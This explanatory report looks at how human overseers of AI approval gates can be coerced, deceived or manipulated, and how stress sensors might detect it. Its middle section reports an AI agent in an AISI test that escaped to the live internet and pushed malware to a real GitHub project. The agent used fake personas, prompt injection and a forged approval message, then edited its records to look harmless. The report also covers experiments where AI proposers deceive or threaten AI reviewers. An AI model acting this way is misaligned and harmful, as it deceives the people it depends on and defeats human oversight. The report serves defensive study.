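# Detecting coercion or manipulation of human overseers of AI systems

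## What does it mean for an AI overseer to be coerced, deceived or manipulated?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that at least one person supervises an AI system, usually with the authority to change what it does. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. One form of oversight is an approval gate, where the system must stop until a person approves its next action. That person is an overseer, someone whose approval, refusal or intervention the system's actions depend on.

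An approval gate also makes the overseer a target, because a criminal, a colleague or the AI system itself may find it easier to threaten or mislead the overseer than to break the software. Several kinds of evidence might reveal this. The overseer's body may show stress, for example through skin conductance (how well the skin carries a weak current), which rises with arousal because arousal causes sweating. The overseer may work or answer differently from usual. A context check, which examines who asked for the approval, through which channel and whether their claims are true, may find something wrong. Or the overseer may use a duress code, a secret input that looks like normal compliance but signals to the system that the user is acting under threat. How much each of these can reveal depends on what the attacker did.

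Suppose a payments company lets an AI agent maintain its software. The agent has written a change to the code that releases refunds. Once approved, the change will affect real payments within minutes, so the agent stops and asks an engineer to review it. Her screen shows a summary, the altered lines, a test report and two buttons, Approve and Refuse. In every case below, she presses Approve, and the company's log records an approval by the right person from the right account.

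### Three ways to get a bad approval

Coercion makes someone comply by threatening to leave them worse off if they refuse. For example, a caller tells the engineer that he will hurt her son unless the change is live by six o'clock. From that moment, she is under duress. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) adds that the person making the threat must have no independent right to restrict the victim's choices in this way. This condition matters at work because some threats there are legitimate. A manager may warn the engineer that she will lose her job if she approves changes carelessly, but has no right to threaten her with dismissal unless she approves this change without reading it, so that second threat is coercion.

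Deception gives someone a false belief that they then act on. London and Heidari describe it as control over the information that reaches the victim, and their cases also apply to the payment system. The attacker can hide an option (the engineer never learns that she could release the change to one per cent of customers), misstate what is feasible (the old code supposedly stops working at midnight), or misstate what an option is worth (the test report shows passes for tests that failed).

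Many definitions also require intent. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports broad agreement that a deceiver intends to make someone believe something the deceiver thinks is false. This intent is hard to establish for a language model, which can also produce false statements without it, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) expresses doubt that AI assistants literally intend to deceive anyone. An invented test result misleads the engineer whether or not the model intended it to, which is the reason for defining deception by its effect.

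Manipulation steers a decision by bypassing or exploiting the person's reasoning, with or without false statements. For example, an AI agent might send an engineer a request at 5:50 pm on a Friday, after forty trivial ones. The request praises her judgement, mentions that two senior colleagues are waiting, and lists every test that passed. All of this is true, but the request omits that nobody has written a test for large refunds. Gabriel and colleagues list flattery, emotional pressure, perceived authority and selective transparency among the ways an AI assistant could influence people.

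Carroll and colleagues describe manipulation along four axes: whether training gives the system an incentive to influence people, whether the system plans around that influence, how covert the influence is, and how much harm it does. They argue that a model trained to maximise human approval of its outputs probably has an incentive to win that approval by any means that works. An agent rewarded for finishing tasks would plausibly have a similar incentive to get past the engineer at an approval gate.

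Whether manipulation must be covert is more disputed. Carroll and colleagues think it probably must be, because influence that a person notices is persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they don't. Gabriel and colleagues say only that manipulation is commonly covert. They also point out that awareness comes in degrees, so the engineer may notice the flattery and still not know how much it influenced her.

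Carroll and colleagues classify deception as a special case of manipulation. Distinguishing the two is still useful for detection, because checking a message against the facts can expose a false claim but not a slanted message that is true.

The attacks differ most in whether the victim knows about them. Gabriel and colleagues observe that people under coercion tend to be aware of it, unlike many victims of manipulation and deception. The engineer with the threatening caller knows that something is wrong, may be frightened, and could use a duress code if she had one. The engineer with the forged test report may be calm and sure of her decision, with no stress to detect and no reason to use a duress code. Asking her whether she was influenced doesn't help much either. Carroll and colleagues warn that people can be mistaken about what a system is doing to them, and that asking about influence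 can itself prompt them to say yes.

Bribery, fatigue and honest error can produce the same bad approval. A bribe adds a reward for approving without making refusal worse, as a threat would. The bribed engineer knows what she is doing and has chosen it. Fatigue can occur without an attacker, though an attacker can exploit it, as in the Friday request. An engineer who makes an honest error has accurate information and enough time but misreads a line of code.

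### Which condition of effective oversight each attack breaks

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer a way to say what has gone wrong in each case. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

- Causal power: the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does nothing fails this test.
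- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which intervention would help.
- Self-control: the overseer can decide for any available course of action and follow it through.
- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to do the job properly.

Each condition can be met to different degrees, and the degree required depends on the setting. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) relates the conditions to the design of oversight jobs, and acknowledges that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests or ill intentions from overseeing badly.

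Deception undermines epistemic access. The engineer with the forged test report can refuse, is free to refuse and wants to protect customers, but she does not know that she has a reason to refuse. Bribery undermines fitting intentions. Exhaustion weakens both self-control and epistemic access, while time pressure can weaken epistemic access alone if the engineer has only seconds to read a warning. None of these affects causal power, since the Refuse button still works. An attacker who disables the button removes causal power without influencing the engineer.

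Coercion can be interpreted as a loss of self-control, but the examples Sterz and colleagues give of such a loss are boredom, severe lack of sleep, intoxication and seizures, all of which impair the mind. Carroll and colleagues hold that coercion leaves decision-making capacity intact, because the victim reasons correctly and picks the one option the coercer has left open. The two accounts are compatible only because Sterz and colleagues also require an overseer to be free in her actions. The threatened engineer thinks clearly but is not free, so a test for drowsiness, intoxication or confusion would not detect that she is being coerced.

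Manipulation fits in more than one place in the scheme. A selective summary damages epistemic access, as does anchoring, in which people who see a system's answer first then notice mainly the evidence that agrees with it. Guilt and false urgency affect self-control more than epistemic access. A long run of reliable outputs can produce what psychologists call learned carelessness, which Sterz and colleagues say may count as a failure of self-control or of intentions.

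Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions are jointly sufficient for moral responsibility. On that view, the bribed engineer is responsible for the approval, but the coerced or deceived engineer, who lacks one of the three conditions, is not. A check that detects only that something is wrong with an approval cannot determine whether the engineer is responsible for it.

### Oversight as an attack surface

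Two of the researchers behind the four conditions later worked with staff of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security to study how an attacker might undermine those conditions. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) argues that oversight adds a new attack surface, a set of points at which an attacker could enter or exploit a system. The paper treats the whole arrangement, including the people, as if it were a computer application and applies threat modelling, which means mapping the application, listing the threats, choosing countermeasures and reviewing the result.

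Their model has six parties. At the payments company these would be the users (customers and the staff who give the agent work), the AI system, the overseer, the software that helps her review requests, her superiors, and an external advisory board that issues guidelines. Five privilege boundaries separate parties with different rights, including the right to intervene on one another. One lies between the users and the AI system, and the other four separate the overseer from the users, the AI system, her superiors, and the advisory board. Her superiors can legitimately give her instructions, so a manager who pressured her would be using a channel that the company built, and a filter for outside intruders would not detect the pressure.

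The model lists the four conditions as assets to protect, next to the usual security goals of confidentiality, integrity and availability. It then sorts threats with STRIDE, an established checklist whose letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

Spoofing is the use of someone else's credentials. A phishing email may trick the engineer into giving away her password, or a misaligned AI agent may use poorly secured tools to find it and approve its own request. Ditz and colleagues count both as attacks on self-control, because the system then attributes the attacker's actions to her. The label is a stretch, since the engineer may still have full control of herself while someone else uses her password. Stronger login checks can address spoofing but not coercion, where the right person logs in with her own password.

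Coercion and bribery appear under repudiation, defined in the model as performing prohibited operations, often by exploiting poor tracking of who did what. Ditz and colleagues reason that a coerced or bribed overseer can carry out forbidden actions and, with access to the log files, hide them. Coercion threatens self-control, bribery threatens fitting intentions, and both also threaten confidentiality and integrity. This classification draws attention to records, which are a weak defence against coercion. A log that nobody can alter proves that the engineer approved the refund change, but it contains nothing about the caller.

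The countermeasures are intrusion detection, encryption, network management, transparency about the system's components, training for overseers, and red teaming, in which a friendly team simulates attacks. Only training deals with coercion directly. It would include protocols for escalating coercion attempts, access to secure whistleblowing channels, and preparation for working under stress. The authors suggest awareness courses, simulated phishing and role play to counter manipulation, and conflict-of-interest policies and mandatory disclosure to counter bribery.

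Ditz and colleagues propose no way to detect a coerced overseer. The intrusion detection system monitors computers and networks, and the escalation protocols depend on the victim to recognise the threat and dare to report it. An engineer who believes a report will get her son hurt may well stay silent. In a worked example about an eye clinic, they recommend several layers of oversight, with power spread between different parties, but this is meant to address the problem of doctors having to expose their own mistakes. They call their list a minimal set and leave it to later research to find further measures and evaluate how well the common ones work.

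### Traces an attack could leave

Three quantities describe how well a detector performs. Sensitivity is the share of coerced, deceived or manipulated approvals that the detector flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of free and informed approvals that it flags. The base rate is the share of all approvals that are coerced, deceived or manipulated.

The traces in the table follow from the definitions and the engineer's case. They are hypotheses about where to look, and only experiments can show which appear reliably. The table includes fatigue and honest error because they can look like attacks.

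| What happened | Body | Behaviour | Messages | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion | Arousal, such as a faster pulse or higher skin conductance | Hesitation, or a much shorter review than usual; a duress code, if she has one | A threat, probably outside company channels | An unknown caller or visitor, an odd hour or place, a superior with an unusual interest in the result |
| Deception | Probably nothing | A normal review and confident answers that rest on a false belief | Claims that do not match the code, tests or logs | A forged sender or an altered report |
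| Manipulation | Little, or the mild arousal of hurry | Fewer questions, quick approval, reliance on the agent's summary | Flattery, guilt, urgency, appeals to authority, true but selective facts | A risky request at the end of a shift or in a long run of trivial ones |
| Bribery | Perhaps nerves about discovery | Eagerness to handle particular requests, skipped steps, edited logs | An offer, probably on a private channel | Unexplained money or an undisclosed interest |
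| Fatigue | Signs of tiredness | Slow or careless work on all requests alike | Nothing unusual | A long shift or a heavy queue |
| Honest error | Nothing unusual | An ordinary review with one slip in it | Accurate information | Nothing unusual |

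## Have people who approve AI actions been pressured or deceived?

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to get malicious code past a human reviewer by inventing people who vouched for it. This happened during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that studies what the most capable AI models can do. The reviewer maintained an open-source program and decided which outside changes to accept. The maintainer had no part in the test and no job overseeing AI systems but, like the engineer at the payments company, could decide whether to allow what the agent was trying to do.

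### The attempt on the maintainer

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking exercises. AISI tested seven models on them in 122 runs, each of which required an agent to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. In 10 runs, agents went beyond the simulation and took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that they occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions, in one of its 35 runs. One Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions in a single sustained effort.

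Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, reconstructs how that effort began. After its permitted attempts failed, the agent noticed that a machine in the test network contacted GitHub, a website where developers share and review code. It searched GitHub for the software it believed the machine was downloading and chose a project whose developers had no link to the test. To get past GitHub's sign-up checks, it used a proxy service and Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. It then submitted malicious code in a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer can accept or reject. This was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which someone tampers with software to compromise its users.

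The agent tried several ways to get the change accepted, according to Willison (2026), a software developer's commentary on AISI's technical report. It presented the pull request as a fix for a crash, emailed both of the project's maintainers under invented names, and sent five file transfers. It hid instructions for AI coding tools in a bug report, a technique known as prompt injection. It also forged a maintainer's approval instead of seeking it, by leaving a fake bot message telling the next AI agent that the change was already approved and only needed to be merged.

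Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, was looking for projects to contribute to when he found the pull request and posted a public warning that it contained malware. NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, a syndicated Reuters story, reports that the agent denied this from its first account. It then used a second account, in the name of an engineer in Germany, to say the code was clean and press the maintainer to accept it. AISI's summary of the model's reasoning, which Willison quotes, includes a plan to post the second opinion a few minutes after the first so that it would look independent. The first account then thanked the second for its "independent verification". AISI adds that the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity.

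The false statements about the code were deception. The staged agreement was also manipulation, because it exploited the reasonable habit of trusting two people more than one. AISI describes the fake accounts as putting pressure on the maintainer, but it reports no threat, so this was not coercion.

### What stopped the attack, and what exposed the agent

AISI credits a human reviewer with catching the code. Reuters gives the student, Demir, more credit, reporting that he spotted the malware and warned the project before its creator rejected the change "for security reasons". Demir told Reuters that the fake accounts' arguments "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone." He asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to check his suspicion, and held firm when it agreed with him.

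The agent invented a second reviewer to attack the credibility of the person giving the warning in front of the decision-maker. An agent could use the same tactic against any safeguard that relies on a colleague speaking up. In this case, the person who gave the warning was a stranger who happened to be building his portfolio after more than 20 internship rejections.

AISI's security team discovered the problem on the morning of 28 July through an alert about data leaving a test system via Tor, not through the warning or the refusal. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, found the pull request, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Agents had been acting outside the test since 25 July, and the timeline of the main attack covered 34.5 hours. AISI acknowledges that the alert came from general network monitoring and that it had no live monitoring designed for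 the evaluation. An agent that reached GitHub without Tor might have continued for longer. Anthropic claims that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, but those systems were not monitoring this test.

Checks on the maintainer's state played no part, and a deceived reviewer may not have shown any stress. The useful evidence was in the code, the accounts and the network traffic. Even so, AISI judges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. A member of the public opened the suspicious code in an isolated environment, but the agent still briefly had access to that environment.

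Piergiorgio Ladisa, a researcher in software supply-chain security, told Reuters that human hackers had tried at least once before to trick an open-source maintainer into accepting malicious code. He is concerned about AI agents because they can make many such attempts.

### How far the test conditions explain it

AISI asks for caution in interpreting the incident, partly because its own choices made the behaviour possible. It had deliberately given the agents open internet access. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous activity, so the models had fewer safeguards than the public versions. The instructions did not rule out social engineering, which means tricking people to get into their systems. Because of a fault in the task, some agents were also told that the intended route was off limits, which left them little or no chance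 of solving the task within the rules. AISI does not consider the fault a full explanation, because some agents behaved the same way when they had the instructions they needed.

It is harder to tell whether the agent knew that its targets were real. In August, AISI called the evidence mixed. Its researchers then rebuilt the situation in simulation, gave the model a summary of its actions so far, and either let it continue or questioned it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The Indian Express reports that editing the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did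 not reduce the rate of attack.

These findings weaken the defence that the agent misunderstood a game. Järviniemi and colleagues also point out that invalid justifications can make a model harder to monitor. Software that scans an agent's reasoning for plans to deceive a person may find only a statement that no real person is involved.

Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that when Anthropic replayed the incident from a particular point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack on the GitHub project in 83 per cent of replays, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between AISI and Anthropic over whether the improvement in newer models came from better training or from the models recognising that they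 were in a test. If recognition explains much of the improvement, low attack rates in replays are weak evidence of how those models would treat an overseer at a real approval gate.

### Experiments in which the overseer is another AI

Mythos 5 used deception without being instructed to. One incident cannot show which kind of influence works best on an overseer. The closest evidence on that question comes from controlled experiments in *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The overseer in these experiments is a language model, so the results do not measure how people respond.

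Three of their five test environments are approval gates. One agent, the proposer, asks another agent, the reviewer, to approve something:

- a business proposal, which the reviewer compares with a data-protection policy
- a piece of code with a known type of vulnerability
- a draft research report, which the reviewer compares with the plan that the researchers registered before the study

Every request contains grounds for refusal. The proposer and reviewer exchange at most eight messages, and the reviewer must decide by the last one. In the baseline runs, the proposer simply makes its request. In the others, it is instructed to persuade, deceive or coerce. Smith and colleagues ran each combination of proposer, reviewer and scenario 100 times per condition, using three models as reviewers.

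To make coercion possible, the proposer received tools for hurting the reviewer. Some imposed operational penalties on the reviewing agent, and others raised the risk of financial and reputational harm to a named human in the scenario. The reviewer saw the consequences as system alerts, which made the threats credible.

The table gives the increase in approvals over the baseline, in percentage points, across the three approval gates. If a reviewer approved 10 in 100 flawed requests at baseline, an increase of 31 points would mean about 41 in 100. The middle column covers all runs in which the proposer had the instruction, including those in which it declined to follow it. The last column covers only runs in which it tried to follow the instruction and broke none of the experimenters' rules.

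| Instruction to the proposer | Increase, all runs | Increase, rule-abiding attempts only |
|---|---|---|
| Deceive | 31.2 | 35.5 |
| Persuade | 18.9 | 17.7 |
| Coerce | 5.7 | 15.0 |

Part of each increase comes from repetition. Baseline runs ended at the reviewer's first decision, but a proposer told to influence the reviewer could keep arguing after a refusal. This gave the reviewer more chances to say yes. An overseer who gets the same request again after refusing it would be in a similar position.

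Deception had the largest effect, and it also appeared in the other conditions. The instructions for persuasion forbade fabrication, yet 57 per cent of the persuasion transcripts contained a false claim, against 3.5 per cent at baseline. Smith and colleagues therefore interpret the persuasion result for all runs as the effect of telling an agent to persuade, not of honest persuasion. The most common technique was an appeal to authority, found in 87 per cent of the persuasion transcripts.

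Some of the claims that worked could not be confirmed or refuted with the available evidence. In the code reviews, some approvals in the deception condition involved no proven falsehood. Most of these rested partly on claims about how the software would run, such as which traffic a load balancer (a device that distributes requests among servers) lets through. The proposer had no way of knowing whether these claims were true, and the reviewer repeated them as fact. The payments engineer could face the same difficulty if the agent tells her that only internal staff can reach the refund code, since there may be nothing on her screen to confirm or contradict it.

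The coercion results are harder to interpret. Coercion had no detectable effect on the data-protection reviews, but it increased approvals by around 30 points in each of the other two settings when Smith and colleagues counted only rule-abiding attempts. The figure across all runs is much smaller, partly because Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to coerce in 95 per cent of its runs. But the rule-abiding runs are a selected group, which can distort the comparison. Using the assigned instruction to correct for this gives an estimated effect of 9.5 points for a coercion attempt, or about 6 after a further allowance for the method's weakness.

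Models that made more threats were not clearly more likely to win approval. Kimi K2.6 made threats in 98 per cent of its coercion runs and Claude Opus 4.6 almost never made them at these gates, yet each won approval in 18 per cent of its runs. Threats rarely came without arguments, so an approval that followed a threat could have been a response to either.

When the reviewers refused after a threat, they named the coercion 80 per cent of the time and usually added that it had no bearing on their assessment. When they approved, they never gave the threat as their reason. Smith and colleagues suggest that the arguments alone may have convinced the reviewer, or that the reviewer may have used them to give in without appearing to back down. Either way, the reasons given for an approval would not have revealed that coercion caused it. The transcripts did contain the threats, unlike the payments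 company's log.

Coercion's weak effect on AI reviewers offers little reassurance about human overseers. An AI reviewer has no children or body that could be harmed, and the harm in these scenarios was to its task, its tools or a stranger. The deception result probably applies better to people, because it depends largely on what a reviewer can verify, and people also can't verify everything. But a person can get tired, become suspicious or phone a colleague, so the 31-point increase is not an estimate for human overseers.

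Smith and colleagues also acknowledge limits to their study. Giving the proposer power to hurt the reviewer assumes badly designed oversight, and they do not consider such oversight especially realistic where the stakes are high. They did not control for models recognising that they were in a test. The samples for individual pairings of models were too small to reliably detect effects below roughly 13 to 25 points. They also studied agents in pairs, whereas the agent in the AISI incident posed as several people at once.

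AI systems have also made threats in other settings. Smith and colleagues cite 2025 work in which frontier models resorted to blackmail in hypothetical settings, and wargames in which models made threats and carried them out.

### What the cases cannot reveal about frequency

The figure of nine in 43 runs, about 21 per cent, is not the rate at which Mythos 5 deceives people who approve its work. Each run was an attempt at a hacking challenge under conditions that AISI had made unusually permissive, and only some of the unsanctioned actions targeted a person with something to approve. The runs were also not independent, as AISI found that later agents discovered and used accounts and instructions that one agent had left on GitHub. Anthropic's replays each began at a chosen point in the incident, so the 83 per cent is the chance of an attack once an agent has reached that point and does not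 show how often agents reach it.

The experiments on AI reviewers measure how easily a reviewer gives way once an attack is under way. They were not designed to measure how often attacks occur, since the reviewer should have refused every request and every proposer outside the baseline was told to influence the reviewer.

Successful attacks are also the least likely to be counted. If the maintainer had believed the fake accounts, the project's history would have contained one more accepted change with a favourable review. AISI learned of the attack only because the agent used Tor, and afterwards began auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed. A company that reviews only its reported incidents would likewise miss attacks that nobody noticed. The incident and the experiments provide no rate for coercion of human overseers, because nobody in them threatened a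 real person to obtain an approval. Estimating the base rate would require a representative sample of human approvals and an independent way to find out why each was given.

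## Can bodily stress signals reveal coercion?

When the caller threatens the engineer's son, her body may show signs of stress. In laboratory experiments, skin sensors have distinguished stressed people from calm ones with few errors, but the calm people were resting or doing a simple task. At an approval gate, a sensor would have to distinguish an overseer who is being threatened from one who is stressed for some other reason.

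### How a threat becomes a reading

When the engineer hears the threat, her brain activates the sympathetic nervous system, the network of nerves that prepares the body to fight or flee. Within a few seconds, these nerves trigger her sweat glands, which are especially dense on the palms and fingers. Salty sweat conducts electricity, so her skin conductance rises. Her heart beats faster, and her breathing usually becomes quicker and shallower. She can slow her breathing on purpose, but she has no direct control over her sweat glands.

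Bodily stress signals also occur without a threat, which is a problem for the polygraph (lie detector) too. In *Fighting Coercion Attacks in Key Generation using Skin Conductance* (2010), Gupta and Gao preferred skin conductance to heart rate partly because jogging and heavy work also raise heart rate. But temperature, humidity and skin lotion, among other things, affect skin conductance. *Smart Devices and Multimodal Systems for Mental Health Monitoring* (2026) notes that laboratories control caffeine, exercise, sleep and medication, all of which vary widely in daily life and can affect bodily measurements.

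A skin conductance sensor passes a current between two points on the skin, often two fingers. Gupta and Gao's device took 30 readings a second. The signal has a slowly drifting level and short peaks, called skin conductance responses, that often follow something startling or stressful. Many wristbands also measure the pulse by shining light into the skin and detecting the change in blood volume with each beat. A chest strap can record breathing.

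A single reading means little without a comparison. People react very differently to the same stressor, depending on their age, sex, body mass and fitness, according to *Mental Stress Detection Using Physiological Sensors and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A detector can allow for this by first recording each person when calm. Gupta and Gao built such a baseline into a cryptographic key, a secret number that unlocks an account or a file:

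1. During enrolment, the software takes several ten-second recordings of the calm user and turns each into a set of features. In the published formula, each feature is the average conductance over the ten seconds multiplied by a fixed random number.
2. For each feature, the software calculates the mean μ and the standard deviation σ across the recordings, and compares them with a threshold t. If μ + kσ is below t, the feature is reliably low. If μ − kσ is above t, it is reliably high. The designer chooses k, which sets how strict the test is.
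3. The software builds a table with a "low" and a "high" entry for each feature. If a feature is reliable, the entry that matches the calm state holds a genuine piece of the key and the other holds random data. If it is unreliable, both entries hold genuine pieces.
4. When the user logs in, a new recording selects one entry for each feature. The software joins the pieces and tries the resulting key.

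Suppose one of the engineer's features has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.4 when she is calm, and that k is 1.25 and t is 3.1. Since 2.0 + 1.25 × 0.4 = 2.5, which is below 3.1, the feature counts as reliably low. If fear raises it to 4.0, the software selects random data and that piece of the key is wrong. The software can correct only a couple of wrong pieces. With a higher k, the system locks out fewer calm users but admits more frightened ones.

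Every feature is a multiple of the same average, so the method depends on the level of conductance and not on the shape of the signal. A warm room could therefore affect the key in the same way as a threat.

### A key that a frightened user cannot produce

A duress code relies on the victim to send a signal. Gupta and Gao instead wanted to make compliance impossible. They reasoned that an attacker who knows a frightened user can't produce the key has no reason to threaten anyone. They assume attackers know this, and acknowledge that the user could be in danger if an attacker doesn't, but they don't address that problem.

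The researchers recruited 43 students aged 18 to 30, four of whom pulled the sensors off their fingers when they became nervous. The remaining 39 completed two tests in a quiet, air-conditioned office, keeping the hand with the sensors as still as possible. One test compared pleasant pictures with a horror film, to which the researchers added the sound of a fake, accelerating heartbeat.

The other test began with a typing task and a warning that pressing the Alt key would crash the computer and destroy the data. The researchers had set the computer to restart after three minutes regardless of what the participant did. They left the participant alone with the error messages, then came back, inspected the keyboard and accused the participant of negligence. Some participants kept apologising, and some confessed to pressing the key.

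In the accusation test, at the settings Gupta and Gao highlight, 3.2 per cent of recordings from stressed participants still produced the correct key, and 2.2 per cent of recordings from calm participants did not. As a stress detector, the system therefore had a sensitivity of 96.8 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 2.2 per cent. The horror film gave worse results, which Gupta and Gao attribute to some clips not being frightening enough.

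The full design also uses a spoken password, so the key depends on who is speaking as well as how calm they are. Strangers and stressed users obtained the key in 6 to 15 per cent of attempts at the lower thresholds and in up to 22 per cent at the higher ones. Calm users failed in at most 4.5 per cent of attempts.

These participants were frightened or felt guilty, as coerced people might, but nobody threatened them with consequences for refusing a demand. Gupta and Gao chose the highlighted settings from results on the same 39 people, so the system would probably make more errors on a new group. They did not ask anyone to return on another day. They also expect the system to lock out more legitimate users who are happy, sad or angry. The four people who removed their sensors may have been among the most frightened, and an overseer who did the same would leave the system with no reading.

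### Threatening someone who guards another person's account

In *Coercion Resistance in Authentication Responsibility Shifting*, Gupta, Ding and Gao (2012) studied a situation closer to an overseer's, in which a helper vouches for someone else during login. For example, an employee who has lost her security token phones a colleague. He recognises her voice, logs in to his own account and obtains a temporary code for her. An attacker could threaten this colleague instead of the employee. The payments engineer is in a similar position, because the money she can release isn't hers. The researchers wanted to know whether a threatened helper would still be nervous when the loss would fall on someone else.

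Thirty students took part, and the researchers excluded one who had not understood the story. A researcher who played the account's owner told each participant that both laptops in the room were hers. She secretly used her phone to lock one and gave the participant its password as if by accident. The participant then watched a video of pleasant pictures with soothing music while the sensor recorded a calm baseline.

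A second researcher, playing the attacker, came in, rudely sent the owner out and copied passwords from her browser in full view of the participant. The owner returned and, after the attacker left, spoke badly of him. The attacker then came back, sent her out again, tried to guess the laptop's password and demanded it from the participant. He threatened to complain to his professor, who he said would take strict action.

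Afterwards, 25 of the 29 participants (86 per cent) said they had felt nervous and stressed, and the other four were neutral. Only four participants had given up the password. One of them said they had felt intimidated, and another said the owner could change the password.

The paper reverses the usual meanings of two error rates, using "false-alarm rate" for the share of recordings under pressure that passed as calm and "miss rate" for the share of calm recordings that the system rejected. In the usual terms, the system had a sensitivity of 96.9 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 1.7 per cent at the settings the authors highlight.

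Gupta's doctoral thesis, *Exploiting Human Factors in User Authentication* (2013), breaks down the results by person. The system classed 28 of the 29 participants as nervous during the confrontation, including all four who gave up the password. The participant it missed had reported some nervousness, but later comments suggested anger instead. Four participants called themselves neutral, but the system classed all of them as nervous. Gupta suggests that skin conductance may reveal a change before the person feels it, but the system could also have been wrong about these four, and the study had no third measure to check against.

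Participants' expectations suggest that responsibility for other people's property might produce a weaker reaction. When asked about the real world, 15 expected to be more nervous if someone forced them to reveal their own secret than someone else's, two expected the opposite, and 12 gave the same answer for both. But the measured change in skin conductance was larger than in the 2010 experiment, where participants believed they were in trouble themselves. Gupta and colleagues warn against reading much into this because the two experiments were so different.

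Gupta also designed a login system around the result. The helper's code stays encrypted until a second server, separate from the one that checks the password, receives the correct key derived from the helper's skin conductance. An approval gate could work the same way, so that the engineer's approval would take effect only after the second server confirmed that she was calm. A thief with her password would still need her skin conductance, but she would also be unable to approve anything on days when she was anxious for reasons unrelated to coercion.

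### Why the low error rates don't settle the question

A detector at an approval gate has to catch people who give in, and only four of the 29 participants complied. The system detected all four, but with so few people, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for its sensitivity extends down to about 40 per cent.

Another weakness is that the false-alarm rate was measured only on calm recordings. Gupta and colleagues took 26 recordings from each participant during the relaxing video, used ten to build the baseline and tested the system on the other 16. The 1.7 per cent therefore reflects how much a person's signals vary during one relaxing video. Engineers approve changes during outages, before deadlines and after arguments, and the study did not record anyone making free decisions under such conditions.

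The confrontation also differed from the video in more than the threat. It involved a rude stranger, a conversation and a decision about whether to betray someone's trust, and it always came last. Any of these differences might raise skin conductance. The researchers could have isolated some of their effects by having the same stranger make a harmless request, or by having the owner herself demand a difficult decision in a hurry. Without such a comparison, the study cannot distinguish the effect of coercion from the strain of any hard choice.

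The threat was mild as well. Only 11 of the 29 participants agreed that the attacker was going to complain to the professor, and some thought they could easily defend themselves if he did. Gupta argues that the results are therefore conservative, since a real attacker would frighten people more. Greater fear would plausibly make coercion easier to detect, at least if the victim approves soon after the threat, but it would not reduce false alarms among people who are stressed for other reasons. The participants were also young students, whose reactions may differ from those of professionals who make risky decisions every week.

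### A music-based login that was never tested under coercion

*Chill-Pass* (Wolotsky, Husain and Choe, 2016) describes a login system that plays the user a minute of music chosen to give them chills. A headset records brain waves and a wristband records heart rate, and the software compares the result with an earlier recording. In theory, a frightened user will not react to the music in the usual way, so the recordings won't match.

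Wolotsky and colleagues report an accuracy of 91.76 per cent for recognising users, not for detecting coercion. They tested five students and did not coerce any of them. They considered real threats unethical, and thought simulating coercion with extreme stress was undesirable and largely unnecessary.

Even as a measure of recognition, the figure is less impressive than it looks. It comes from 85 comparisons between recordings. In five, the right person listened to the right music, and the system accepted all five. In the other 80, someone else tried to log in, and the system wrongly accepted seven. A system that refused everybody would have been correct in 80 of the 85, or 94 per cent.

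The figure also omits 15 comparisons in which the right person heard the wrong music. Wolotsky and colleagues exclude these because a real login would always use the registered music. The system accepted ten of the 15, partly because a person's normal heart rate and brain waves are similar from one recording to the next. It evidently tolerates some change in the user's reaction, and the experiment cannot show whether fear would change the reaction enough to make the system reject the login.

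The case for resistance to coercion therefore depends on a theory about dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. Wolotsky and colleagues argue that music releases dopamine in the mesolimbic region and stress releases it in the ventral striatum, so the two should affect the body differently. But their sensors do not measure dopamine, and the ventral striatum is one of the main targets of the mesolimbic pathway.

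### Stress detectors at work and in daily life

Research on wristbands gives a better idea of how stress detection might perform on an ordinary working day. *Beyond EDA* (2026), a systematic review, notes that methods that perform well in the laboratory often do worse in daily life, where movement, surroundings and behaviour affect the signals. *Quantifying Mental Stress Using Cardiovascular Responses* (2025) finds it unclear whether the stress that researchers induce in a laboratory resembles stress outside it.

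In *When Wellness Stress Detection Enters Healthcare Workflows*, Kwon, Yoon and colleagues (2026) measured how well stress detectors transfer from one setting to another. They used three public datasets recorded with the same model of wristband and divided the recordings into 64-second windows. One detector counted skin conductance responses. Another was a statistical model that they trained on two of the datasets and tested on the third.

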